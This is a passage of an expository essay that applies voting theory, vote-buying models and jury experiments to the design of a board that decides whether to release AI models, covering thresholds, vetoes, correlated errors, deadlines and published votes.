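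In Coughlan's model, members communicate through a non-binding straw poll before they vote. Suppose all members of the board of seven report their judgements truthfully, and five are favourable and two are not. Every member can then work out that the odds of safety are 9 × (7/3)³, or 114 to 1. If they all put the cost ratio at 10, all seven vote to release, including the two who had doubts. Nobody has a reason to lie in the poll, because the members agree on what to do with any result. The board releases whenever at least four judgements are favourable, so it makes each error 12.6 percent of the time whether its charter requires four votes or seven.

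The board's equivalent of a mistrial would be to send a model back for more testing whenever the vote is not unanimous. An objection would then delay the model instead of blocking it, so a member with doubts would give up less by objecting. Decisions would be slow, though, because the seven members, if they vote honestly, are unanimous only 8.3 percent of the time and would need about twelve rounds of new evidence on average.

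The straw poll also works only if members share the same view of the stakes. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) illustrate this with a jury of three in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*. Two cautious jurors would convict only if all three pieces of evidence indicate guilt, while the third would convict on any one of them. On a safety board, convicting corresponds to approving a release, and the third juror is a member keen to launch. Under unanimity, this member's report in the straw poll matters only if both cautious members have favourable evidence. He wants a release in that case, so if his own evidence is unfavourable he hides it, and the other two approve a model they would otherwise have rejected. Coughlan had already shown that if members differ in this way and know it, no voting rule can guarantee honest sharing.

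There may be ways around this. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) changed the kind of information members hold so that pieces of evidence could be more or less consistent with each other. They found that members with different preferences could then share everything they knew.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen add the assumption that members do not know how cautious their colleagues are. Under majority rule, a member who is keen to release models then takes a risk if he lies in the discussion. He may persuade a cautious majority to approve a model he wants released, but he may also persuade an equally keen majority to approve one that even he would reject. If the second risk is large enough, he tells the truth. Under unanimity he can exaggerate freely, because his own vote can always stop a bad release. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that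 full sharing is possible under unanimity only if members are certain always to agree once they know all the facts. In their three-person example, with evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, members share honestly under majority rule only if each thinks the chance that a colleague is cautious is between about 43 and 57 percent. When the evidence is right 90 percent of the time, the range widens to between about 26 and 74 percent.

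At 70 percent, the range is too narrow to expect majority rule alone to produce candour. Austen-Smith and Feddersen also conclude that requiring members to declare their biases before the discussion can discourage them from sharing what they know, though a safety board would presumably still want to know which members own shares in the company.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) goes further and allows any form of communication before the vote. It proves that every threshold short of unanimity then makes the same set of outcomes possible. Members can settle on a decision in discussion and all vote for it. If the rule requires four, five or six votes out of seven, no single member can change the result by voting differently. Under unanimity one member can block the decision, so fewer outcomes are possible.

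Gerardi and Yariv compare only what groups could achieve under each rule, so two boards with different thresholds might still settle on different outcomes from the same set. In the proof, members may also vote for a decision they dislike because their own vote would not change it. A board member who publishes a dissent, or who expects to answer for the vote later, has a reason to vote against such a decision anyway. The narrower claim that holds across these papers is that, if members disagree about the stakes, giving each of them a veto makes it safer to mislead the others.

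### Majority rule with a veto

If unanimity makes members conceal their doubts, a board can try to keep each member's veto without requiring everyone to vote yes. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) analyse such rules in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*. Each member can vote yes, no or veto, and the motion passes if it has enough yes votes and no vetoes. They show that these rules are Pareto superior to the unanimous rules in common use, meaning no member is worse off and some are better off.

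The advantage of a separate veto over unanimity is that members can express slight doubt and proof of danger differently. Under unanimity, a member with either one can only approve the motion or block it. With a separate veto, a member with a slight doubt can vote no, while a member with proof of danger can veto.

Suppose the board of seven, at a cost ratio of 10, requires four yes votes and no veto for release. The ordinary vote of a member who doubts the model is safe matters when the others split three to three, and she votes no, as she would under a simple majority. Her veto changes the outcome only if at least four colleagues approve. Four favourable judgements against three unfavourable ones put the odds of safety at 21 to 1, so she has no wish to veto. The board's error rates are therefore the same as under a simple majority, 12.6 percent each, compared with 16 and 52 percent under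 unanimity. But a member who finds that the model helps people make a biological weapon can stop the release alone.

The number of yes votes required should still rise with the stakes. At a cost ratio of 100, a board would do better to require five yes votes than to keep the threshold at four and rely on vetoes to make up the difference. Relying on vetoes makes members guess whether a modest doubt justifies one.

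How far the result applies to safety boards depends on what the veto is for. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe's *Get Rid of Unanimity*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a group that wants to change the status quo only if the change harms none of its members. Some members may share a common goal and others may have private ones, and the veto protects a minority from losing out. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) names NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the bodies that might adopt such a rule. Member states would understandably insist on that protection, but a safety board has no reason to protect a member's private interest in stopping a competitor's product or avoiding blame. The theory supports majority rule with veto over unanimity, because both give every member a veto but unanimity gathers less information from the votes.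 It does not show that every member of a safety board should have a veto, which also depends on how easily someone could buy or pressure one of them.

A board can write the same idea into its charter as an abstention rule, under which a vote against is a veto and an abstention withholds support without blocking the motion. In a 2015 piece for the World Economic Forum, the three economists call this unanimity with constructive abstention and mention their own laboratory experiments, which favour it. The charter must still set how many yes votes a motion needs.

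### Correlated errors

The numbers above assume that members' mistakes are independent, which they are not if all the members read the same briefing from the company. A secret ballot stops members from influencing each other's votes but does not remove influences they already share. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, shared concepts and methods have the same effect as shared evidence, so seven people with the same training may err together even if they read different documents.

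Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, adapted Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share the same evidence. In their model, the facts determine the evidence, with some chance that it misleads, and each juter then interprets it, with some chance of a misreading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of misreadings, which are independent and cancel out, but cannot correct misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

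Suppose the company's briefing points to the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, and each member reads it correctly 75 percent of the time. A member is right either by reading a good briefing correctly or by misreading a bad one, so the chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.7. That is the same accuracy as before, so only the source of the errors has changed. The table assumes honest voting in both cases.

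| Votes needed | False approval, independent errors | False approval, shared briefing | False block, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 8.7% | 32% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 88% |

If members' errors are independent, raising the threshold from four votes to seven makes false approvals more than 500 times rarer. If members share a briefing, it makes them about 12 times rarer, while false blocks are nearly as common as before. Under unanimity, the board approves about 60 times as many dangerous models as the calculation with independent errors predicts, and almost all of these approvals come from briefings that misled everyone.

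A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence of safety when members share a briefing. If nine in ten models are safe and members err independently, seven approvals put the odds of safety at 3,389 to 1. With the shared briefing, five approvals give odds of 61 to 1, six give 78 to 1 and seven give just under 81 to 1. Even a board of a thousand could not get past 81 to 1, because a reader who never made a mistake would reach those odds from the briefing alone. At a cost ratio of 100, the formula for independent members called for five votes, but with the shared briefing no number of votes justifies a release. Dietrich and List similarly conclude that if the evidence in a trial is not good enough, even ten million jurors who all vote guilty cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

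A company that wants to launch may also write a briefing that errs towards presenting its model as safe. If such briefings present 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones as safe, the ceiling drops from 81 to 27.

A second source of evidence raises the limit on how confident the board can be, which more votes cannot do. Suppose an outside team also tests the model, its results also mislead 10 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the company's. If both sets of results indicate that the model is safe, the odds that it is safe are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the board could then release the model, provided its members had read both reports correctly.

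## Models of deadlock, capture and delay

The calculations of error rates assumed that members attend, judge one AI model at a time and have no obligations to outsiders. Economists have also modelled committees whose members bargain over later decisions, accept favours or run out of time. In all these cases, the number of members a faction needs matters a good deal.

### How large a faction has to be

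On a board of n members where a motion needs k votes, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. If the quorum is q, then n − q + 1 members can prevent any decision by staying away. On a board of seven with a quorum of four, that takes four absentees.

Vacancies change these numbers, and how they do so depends on what the charter counts. The table assumes that every sitting member attends.

| Rule | Seven members | Two seats vacant, threshold counts all seats | Two seats vacant, threshold counts those present |
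|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 to pass, 4 to block | 4 to pass, 2 to block | 3 to pass, 3 to block |
| Two-thirds | 5 to pass, 3 to block | 5 to pass, 1 to block | 4 to pass, 2 to block |
| Six-sevenths | 6 to pass, 2 to block | Nothing can pass | 5 to pass, 1 to block |
| Unanimity | 7 to pass, 1 to block | Nothing can pass | 5 to pass, 1 to block |

If the threshold counts all seats, vacancies and recusals both help whoever prefers the default outcome. A company whose board can only halt releases therefore gains by leaving seats empty.

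If the threshold shrinks with the board, the quorum should shrink too. With five members left and a quorum still fixed at four, two members who would lose a vote 3–2 can prevent it by staying away. Staying away lets a losing faction block a motion only when the quorum is larger than the number of votes the motion needs.

### Deadlock

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The expected harm from being outvoted falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero under unanimity. The time and effort of bargaining rise with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold minimises the sum of these two burdens, so it differs between kinds of decision and need not be a simple majority.

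Their argument assumes that the people who would suffer from a bad decision have a vote on it. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm have no seat on the board, so requiring unanimity among seven members doesn't reduce the expected harm from a bad release to zero.

A board can also fail to adopt a change that every member thinks is an improvement, even under majority rule with no vetoes. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) shows how this can happen with a model in which company directors vote at two dates on whether to replace the current policy with an alternative. All directors value a policy's quality, which lies between 0 and 1, and each gets an extra private benefit, b, from policies of the type she prefers. No majority prefers the same type.

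At the second date the board simply picks the better policy, because most directors have no private stake in either one. At the first date a director looks ahead. If the board adopts a good policy now, her colleagues will be reluctant to drop it when her own favourite comes along, whereas a bad policy will be easy to replace. She may therefore vote to keep the bad one, and her colleagues may do the same for their own reasons. If the current policy has quality v₀ and the alternative has a higher quality v₁, the board keeps the worse policy whenever

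p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Here p is the chance that the next alternative is the type a given director prefers, and δ is the weight directors put on the second date relative to the first.

A safety board could face this problem when it chooses a testing standard. All seven members may prefer a proposed standard to the current one. But if one member wants a standard built around cyberattacks and another wants one built around biological weapons, each may worry that a decent general standard would be hard to replace.

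This seems to require strong private interests. With seven directors, p cannot exceed 1/7 in the model. If v₀ is 0.2, v₁ is 0.6 and the second date counts twice as much as the first, b must be at least 6.3, which is more than six times the gap between the worst and best possible policies. With three directors, b would only need to be 2.7.

This kind of deadlock never arises in a one-off vote, so it is a greater risk to a board's standing rules than to its decision on a single AI model. Donaldson and colleagues expect it to be more common when policies last longer and directors serve longer. This is a reason to adopt a new testing standard for one year at a time.

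They also find that giving sitting directors some say over new appointments can reduce deadlock, because a director who expects to have allies later has less need to protect her position now. The drawback is that a majority with a shared bias will act on it. They calculate that shareholders are better off with a diverse board if biases are small and can be better off with an aligned one if biases are large. The second result is hard to apply to a safety board, whose rules are supposed to prevent a majority with a large shared bias.

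Donaldson and colleagues contrast their model with one by Dziuda and Loeper, in which deadlock arises because each voter can veto any change to the current policy. A voter may refuse a change she thinks is right for the moment because restoring the old policy would require everyone's consent. If a safety board requires unanimity, a cautious member might therefore refuse to relax a testing rule for a harmless update. She could agree more easily if the relaxation expired automatically.

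### The price of a vote

A company that wants a release approved could try to win board members over with money or, more plausibly, with consulting work, research access or another term on the board. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a board of seven can be much cheaper to corrupt than a single decision-maker.

Suppose all seven members oppose a release, each would need $1 million to make up for it, and approval takes four votes. The company promises each member $10 for voting yes, plus $1 million if that vote is pivotal, meaning that the motion would have failed without it. Whatever a member does, the motion fails if fewer than three of her colleagues vote yes and passes if more than three do. In both cases, voting yes earns her $10. If exactly three do, her vote decides the outcome, and the $1 million compensates her for the release. Every member is therefore better off voting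 yes, however the others vote. The motion passes 7–0, no vote is pivotal, and the company pays a total of $70.

The scheme works just as well if approval requires five or six votes. It fails under unanimity, because every vote is then pivotal and the company would owe $7 million. Members cannot protect themselves just by talking beforehand, because each still gains by voting yes whatever the others have promised.

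A secret ballot raises the price of buying the board's approval, because the company cannot tell whose vote was pivotal and can base payment only on the result. It then has to fully compensate as many members as the threshold requires. Publishing the votes can also raise the price if members lose standing when outsiders see them approve a bad release. Suppose that loss is worth $0.5 million to each member. Unless the threshold is unanimity, the company's cheapest plan is to buy one more vote than it needs, so that no vote is pivotal, and pay each of those members only for their lost standing. The table applies Dal Bó's reasoning to the board of seven.

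| Votes needed to approve | Published votes, no loss of standing | Published votes, $0.5 million loss of standing | Secret votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Almost nothing | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| 5 | Almost nothing | $3 million | $5 million |
| 6 | Almost nothing | $3.5 million | $6 million |
| 7 | $7 million | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |

The last two figures in the bottom row are the same because a unanimous approval reveals how everyone voted. With a threshold of four, publication protects the board better than secrecy only if the loss of standing exceeds $0.8 million. The worst arrangement is a vote visible to the company but not to the public, because the company can then reward pivotal votes while members risk no loss of standing.

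Dal Bó also finds that members can defeat the nearly free bribery scheme if the charter lets them hear the offers and then vote in secret to switch to unanimity.

The model assumes that the outsider can make detailed promises that members believe, and that members care about the outcome but have no scruples about taking the money. On a small board, somebody would probably report such an offer. But the company may not need to make one, because a member who expects to be outvoted anyway loses little by voting the company's way and may hope for a favour in return.

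Cruder bribes get cheaper for a related reason. *Buying voters* (2024) gives an example in which a buyer needs two votes from three members, and each member's loss is between 0 and 1 but hidden from the buyer. A buyer who approached only two members would have to pay each 1, or 2 in total, to be certain of both. Offering slightly more than 8/27 to all three costs only about 8/9, because each member's vote is then less likely to matter. A buyer therefore benefits if members think their colleagues have already sold their votes. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the union leader Jimmy Hoffa appears to have tried to convince jurors of this.

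The price changes again when a rival can also buy votes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who move in turn, with the loser getting a last chance to win votes back. Suppose a competitor would spend up to $1 million to stop the release, and members are indifferent but vote no unless paid. If the company buys only the four votes it needs, the competitor has to win back just one, so the company must pay each of the four members $1 million. If it buys all seven, the competitor has to win back four, so paying each member $250,000 is enough to deter it. The total falls from $4 million to $1.75 million. Buying all seven costs $2.33 million at a threshold of five, $3.5 million at six and $7 million under unanimity.

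Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out the model for a finite number of voters, which is closer to a small board, and corrected one of the conditions under which a bare majority is cheapest. In practice, the opponents of a release may be campaigners or academics with no money to spend, and then no second bidder pushes up the price. The bought board votes 7–0 in this example, as in the first, so a lopsided vote is not evidence that nobody interfered.

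These prices are all for passing a motion. A higher threshold makes it cheaper for the company to block a motion, such as one to halt a release, because it has to win over fewer members.

No voting threshold protects a board if the company picks all its members, because it can pick people who already agree with it. If the company appoints only some members of a seven-person board, three independent members can block a release that needs five votes for approval. If the board instead needs five votes to halt a release, it must have five independent members, because they have to pass the motion without the company's appointees.

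### How long a board deliberates

The models so far assume that the board votes once, on the evidence it already has. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models members who vote at each date for one of two options or for gathering more information, until enough of them back the same option. In this model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

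Suppose safe and dangerous AI models are equally common, and each test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each board member is ready to decide once the results on one side outnumber those on the other by some margin. On a board of seven, two members need a margin of one, two need a margin of two, two need a margin of three, and one needs a margin of four. If a decision takes four votes, the board stops testing when the margin reaches two, because four members are then ready to decide.

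| Votes needed | Margin at which the board stops | Correct decisions | Tests needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 7 | 4 | 97% | 9.3 |

*Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), one of the two papers behind the 2018 article, analyses a further weakness of majority rule, which is that one extremely impatient member can make deliberation almost collapse. Suppose three members of a board lean towards release, three lean towards holding the model back, and the impatient seventh will give either side its fourth vote. Both groups of three would like more evidence, but each fears that the next test result will send the seventh member to the other side, so each tries to settle the matter at once.

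With a threshold of five, the impatient member's vote is no longer enough for either group to win, so the evidence has to persuade someone else. One extremely patient member can't stall the board under this rule, though she can under unanimity. But Chan and Suen find that most members would choose majority rule if they differed only in what they prefer, or only in how patient they are. In a later laboratory study, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2021), Yariv, Reshidi and colleagues also found that groups were especially hasty under majority rule.

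A charter can set one rule for ending discussion and another for deciding. *Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2010) shows that the rule for ending discussion can matter more. If deliberation is only a small burden, members in the model continue until they all agree, so the voting threshold has no effect, but the number of votes needed to close the discussion still determines how long it lasts. The paper cites a study of 326 cases in Birmingham after English law began to allow majority verdicts, in which juries returned majority rather than unanimous verdicts in only 15.

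A charter could, for example, require five votes to close the discussion and only four to decide. *Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that groups learn too little when any one member can close the discussion, and possibly too much when everyone has to agree to stop. Chan and colleagues find that members of a balanced committee would all rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity. Whether this holds on a safety board depends on who appoints the chair.

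These models assume that evidence keeps arriving while the board waits and that everyone interprets it the same way. A safety board gets new evidence only if the company or an outside laboratory runs more tests. If neither does, a stricter voting rule prolongs the meeting without improving the decision.

### A fixed launch date

A launch date can end deliberation before the board is ready. For example, the same seven members might need as many votes to clear a model as to halt it, and have time for only five tests.

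| Votes needed | No decision by launch | Dangerous models released if the default is release | Dangerous models released if the default is to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 30% | 13% |
| 5 or 6 | 40% | 44% | 4% |
| 7 | 75% | 76% | 1% |

The last two columns swap places for safe models held back by mistake. Without a deadline, a five-vote rule releases 7 percent of dangerous models and holds back 7 percent of safe ones. With the deadline, the same rule releases 44 percent of dangerous models if the default is release, and holds back 44 percent of safe ones if the default is to hold.

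The calculation keeps each member's standard of evidence fixed, but members of a real board would probably adjust theirs. If the default is release, a doubter who asks for one more test may make release more likely, so she has a reason to vote for a halt on thin evidence. If the default is to hold, members who favour release have a similar reason to vote for it on thin evidence. The company usually sets the deadline and decides when to hand over its results. If it leaves time for only two tests, this board cannot reach a five-vote decision, and the default takes effect.

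A board short of time might stop voting early once the result looks clear. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, work out when it can safely do so. They treat a quorum as the point at which the votes already cast are enough to predict how the remaining members would vote. Suppose a board has seven members and every possible split is equally likely at the start. If the first three votes are all for release, their formula gives a 1 in 70 chance that the other four members all object. At 3–1, the chance that the remaining three all object is 1 in 14. On past referendums of the cryptocurrency network Polkadot, their rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28, and fewer than 2 percent of its results would have differed from those at the deadline.

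Bhatt and colleagues' rule requires a smaller lead as the deadline approaches, and eventually none, because it has to choose one option or the other. A safety board with a cautious default does not have to force that choice. Bhatt and colleagues also assume that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. On a safety board, the last member to vote may still be reading the test results, so three quick approvals do little to predict her conclusion.

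Deadlines can sometimes improve a committee's decisions. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models a project that needs the support of two factions and imposes a cost on both, but will benefit only one. If the cost is 30 percent of the benefit, both factions will approve the project only while each has at least a 30 percent chance of benefiting. Once they learn who will benefit, the other faction blocks the project permanently. One faction prefers to wait for more information, and the committee tends to wait too long, so a deadline often helps. Two rival AI companies deciding whether to fund a shared testing centre might be in this position. A committee voting on whether to release an AI model usually is not, because news that the model is dangerous should matter to both factions.

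### Published and secret votes

A member's concern for her reputation can affect her vote even if nobody offers her anything. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models experts who want both to make the right decision and to seem well informed. Well-informed people should tend to agree, so a public split suggests that some members have poor information, which gives the committee a reason to present a united front. A board of such experts might publish few dissents even if its members disagreed a lot in private.

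Committee members who care about their reputation find unconventional decisions more attractive, because going against expectations suggests that the committee knows something others don't. If most AI models are safe, the unconventional decision is to block one, so a board could block some safe models because its members want to look perceptive.

The voting threshold determines which member casts the deciding vote. Members whose preferences differ a lot from the deciding member's may distort what they tell the committee. Visser and Swank conclude that the best rule has to balance honest discussion against having a deciding member whose interests match the public's.

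Requiring a committee to publish its discussions may just move them elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members will respond to published transcripts by holding private pre-meetings, and look for evidence in the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. But in a laboratory test of reputation concerns, Renes and Visser (2018) found only limited evidence that people deliberately form united fronts.

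The effect of publishing individual votes depends on the threshold. *Decision making in committees* (Levy 2007) models members who want to advance their careers. If votes are secret, outsiders judge every member by the group's decision, and members tend to vote for the outcome the rule favors. When a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. If votes are public, a member can build a reputation by voting for the reform, so the committee accepts more reforms.

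On a safety board that needs five votes to approve a release, secret voting would therefore make members more reluctant to approve, and publishing votes would lead to more releases. On a board that needs five votes to halt, publishing votes would lead to more halts. Levy also finds that secret voting can produce better decisions than public voting if the threshold is right.

Publication may make members prepare more carefully. In *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, Gersbach and Hahn find that members work harder when outsiders can see what they do, which makes correct decisions more likely but generally leaves the members worse off.

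These models leave open whose opinion a member cares about. If the company decides reappointments, a member who hopes for another term may care more about the company's opinion than the public's. Votes are also hard to keep secret among seven people who have published their views on AI risk, particularly if the company's staff take the minutes. Because false approvals are easier to notice than false blocks, a member who worries about blame has a reason to vote against release whether or not the board publishes its votes.

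## Laboratory experiments on voting rules and dissent

Experiments can test whether people vote the way the models predict. Economists usually have volunteers guess the colour of a hidden jar and pay them for right answers, so they can count a group's mistakes exactly. Psychologists more often use mock juries, which argue about a realistic case with no agreed right answer, so mistakes can't be counted in the same way. In both kinds of study, the experimenter changes only the voting rule.

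### Votes without discussion

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that a unanimity rule makes members hide their doubts and so convict more innocent people. In groups of three or six, each member saw one ball from a jar and voted on which jar it came from. Under unanimity, a large fraction of members did vote to "convict" when their own ball pointed to innocence. But contrary to the prediction, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

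A larger experiment shows how both results can be true. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) ran 48 sessions with 18 students each at the University of Bonn. In each of 50 rounds, a computer picked a blue or a red jar with equal probability and showed each student one ball, which matched the jar's color 70 percent of the time. Groups of nine then voted, without talking, on whether to choose blue. The voting rule was simple majority, unanimity or majority with a veto. For a safety board, blue corresponds to releasing an AI model and red to holding it back.

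The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds, after the students had practised. "Strategic" voters reason about when their vote would matter, and "sincere" voters vote according to their own ball.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Prediction, strategic voters | Prediction, sincere voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
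| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 48.0% |

Under unanimity, almost all the errors were rejections of proposals that should have passed. Because the two jars were equally likely, an overall error rate of 38 percent means these groups rejected roughly three-quarters of such proposals.

Under unanimity, students with a red ball voted blue 53 percent of the time, while the strategic model predicted 77 percent. Students differed widely, with 41 percent always voting blue after seeing a red ball and 31 percent never doing so. The error rate of a small board under unanimity could therefore depend a good deal on which type of voter its members happened to be.

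Students who saw a blue ball also voted against blue 8 percent of the time, for no obvious reason. That hardly matters under majority rule, but it does under unanimity. If nine members all have favourable evidence and each has an independent 8 percent chance of objecting anyway, at least one will object about half the time. Guarnaschelli and colleagues likewise needed to allow for random error to explain their groups' verdicts.

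If each member of a seven-person board voted at the rates the Bonn students did, unanimity would let through about 5 percent of dangerous models and block 78 percent of safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning gave 16 and 52 percent, respectively, for the board in the earlier example. The experiments therefore weaken the argument that unanimity lets more dangerous models through than a simple majority does, but strengthen the argument that it blocks too many safe ones.

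Other experiments suggest that some strategic voting persists in less artificial conditions. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof than earlier work, and found that people vote strategically but generally less than the theory predicts. In Li and Suzuki's *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (2015), participants voted strategically even though they were not told how reliable their evidence was. Their situation is closer to that of safety board members, who are not given the probability that a test is accurate.

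### A veto for decisive evidence

In a second version of the veto experiment, a single red ball was close to proof that the jar was the red one. Red balls made up 30 percent of the red jar and 1 percent of the blue jar, so a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar. A safety board would be in a similar position if one member had found a serious danger that most colleagues' evidence did not reveal.

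Groups using majority rule were wrong 29 percent of the time here, compared with 13 percent under majority rule with a veto and 10 percent under unanimity, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. When the jar was red, usually only two or three of the nine members had a red ball, and they could not outvote the rest. If everyone had voted for the color of their own ball, a majority would have chosen blue in 90 percent of those rounds.

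Together, the two versions support majority rule with a veto for a board that does not know which kind of evidence it will get. The rule did about as well as a simple majority when each member had only a weak indication, and about as well as unanimity when one member had something decisive. Students also used the veto sparingly. In the version with weak evidence, 91 percent of those who had one never used it in the last 25 rounds.

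But all the students earned more when the group was right, and none had a private reason to block a good proposal. The experiment therefore supports giving members a way to report decisive evidence, but it did not test whether they would abuse it. Ballot labels may also matter, because Bouton and colleagues point out that an unsophisticated member may choose whichever option sounds most like opposition. If that option is an ordinary "no", a member with proof of danger may fail to veto. If it is the veto, as under constructive abstention, a member with a slight doubt may block the motion.

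### Free discussion

The groups in Bonn could not talk, but *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules both with and without discussion. In some groups all members wanted the same outcome, and in others their interests conflicted. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different decisions, roughly as theory predicts. Discussion reduced these differences a good deal and improved groups' results under every rule.

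Participants mostly told the whole group what they had seen, though they could have kept quiet or lied. Coughlan's straw-poll model predicts this for members who agree about the stakes. It is more surprising for members whose interests conflict, because in theory they have reasons to mislead each other.

This suggests that a board's threshold matters most when members vote without meeting, for example by returning a form after reading the company's report. If the charter allows written votes before a launch, it should at least let any one member require a discussion first. The threshold may still matter after a board has talked, because the experiment's participants were strangers with simple evidence to report and little to gain from lying beyond that day's earnings.

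In *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation*, Myers (2012) argues that people's ability to share what they know depends on whether their interests put them in the majority or the minority. On a safety board, colleagues may discount a true warning from the one member known to oppose the company's business.

### Mock juries and the required number of votes

In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict defendants without a unanimous jury. Justice White expected jurors in the majority to keep listening to reasoned objections, while Justice Douglas expected debate to stop once there were enough votes. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington tested these predictions in their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*, which remains useful because it recorded how the jurors argued as well as what they decided.

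Researchers recruited 828 people from jury pools in Massachusetts and formed 69 juries of twelve. All the juries watched the same three-hour film of a murder trial, based on a real case in which a man stabbed another outside a bar. The judge required a unanimous verdict from 23 juries, at least ten votes from another 23, and at least eight from the remaining 23, according to Moss (1984), in *Book Review*. The main results appear in Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*.

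| | Unanimity | Ten of twelve | Eight of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deliberation | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Juries that could not agree | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Verdicts of first-degree murder | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Verdicts of second-degree murder | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Verdicts of manslaughter | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Average holdouts when a jury reached a verdict | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Juries that had to be unanimous took about an hour longer than those that needed eight votes. An extra hour matters little when a board is deciding whether to release an AI model, although waiting for new test results would delay the board far longer. Three of the 23 juries under the unanimity rule deadlocked, compared with one of the other 46.

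The juries that needed fewer votes tended to vote early and then argue for and against a verdict, while unanimous juries more often began with the evidence. Members of small factions spoke less when the majority could win without them, and large factions gained members faster. Most juries do not seem to have tried very hard to persuade everybody, since those that needed ten votes could leave two jurors unpersuaded and left an average of 1.6.

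The unanimous juries' deliberations after eight members agreed are more relevant to a safety board, because eight of twelve is close to a five-sevenths threshold. A jury under the eight-vote rule could have stopped at that point. A quarter of the unanimous juries' corrections of factual and legal errors came after it, as did 27 percent of their requests for further instructions and 34 percent of their discussion of reasonable doubt. Moss reports that in more than 30 percent of these juries, the final verdict differed from the one the eight had favoured.

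This supports Douglas's worry that a majority may stop deliberating before it has heard everything useful, but it is weaker evidence that the later verdicts were better. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington relied on legal experts who thought second-degree murder was correct and a first-degree verdict untenable. Saltzburg objects that the experts' view matched the outcome of the real trial, where the jury may have compromised because it had to be unanimous. He thinks, based on the description of the evidence, that a reasonable jury could have returned any of the four available verdicts, including not guilty.

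The six first-degree verdicts are also weaker evidence than they look. By chance, 28 percent of jurors in the ten-vote juries favoured first-degree murder from the start, compared with 21 percent under unanimity. A fairer comparison uses only juries that began with four to six such jurors. Four of ten convicted of first-degree murder under the ten-vote rule, and none of five did under unanimity. If the rule had no effect, all four convictions would still fall in the ten-vote group about 15 percent of the time. If needing fewer votes made first-degree verdicts more likely, the eight-vote juries should also have returned more of them than the ten-vote juries, but they returned only one.

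Another problem, according to Saltzburg, is that most of the jurors had served before and probably knew that unanimity was normal. When told that eight or ten votes were enough, they may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop there. He suggests telling jurors to continue until everyone has been heard and further discussion seems unlikely to change the verdict. A safety board could easily put the same instruction in its charter. It could then keep a threshold of five votes and still continue the discussion after the fifth vote.

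In 1977, Nemeth compared unanimity with a two-thirds rule in mock juries of six, with similar results. The rule made little difference to verdicts, but jurors who had to be unanimous argued more fully and were more satisfied that they had reached a just result. But satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, and the Massachusetts results on it were mixed. In Massachusetts, jurors who did not need unanimity rated their deliberations as less careful and serious, yet confidence in the verdict was highest in the ten-vote juries, even among the dissenters.

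How persuasive a minority is also depends on which side it takes. *A Jury of One* describes mock-jury research in which minorities arguing for acquittal persuaded other jurors more easily than minorities arguing for conviction. This is probably because a juror needs only a reasonable doubt to acquit. If so, a doubter on a safety board would be more persuasive where the company must show that its model is safe than where the board must show that the model is dangerous. The charter's standard of proof may then affect a 5–2 split as much as its voting threshold does.

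### Real and assigned dissent

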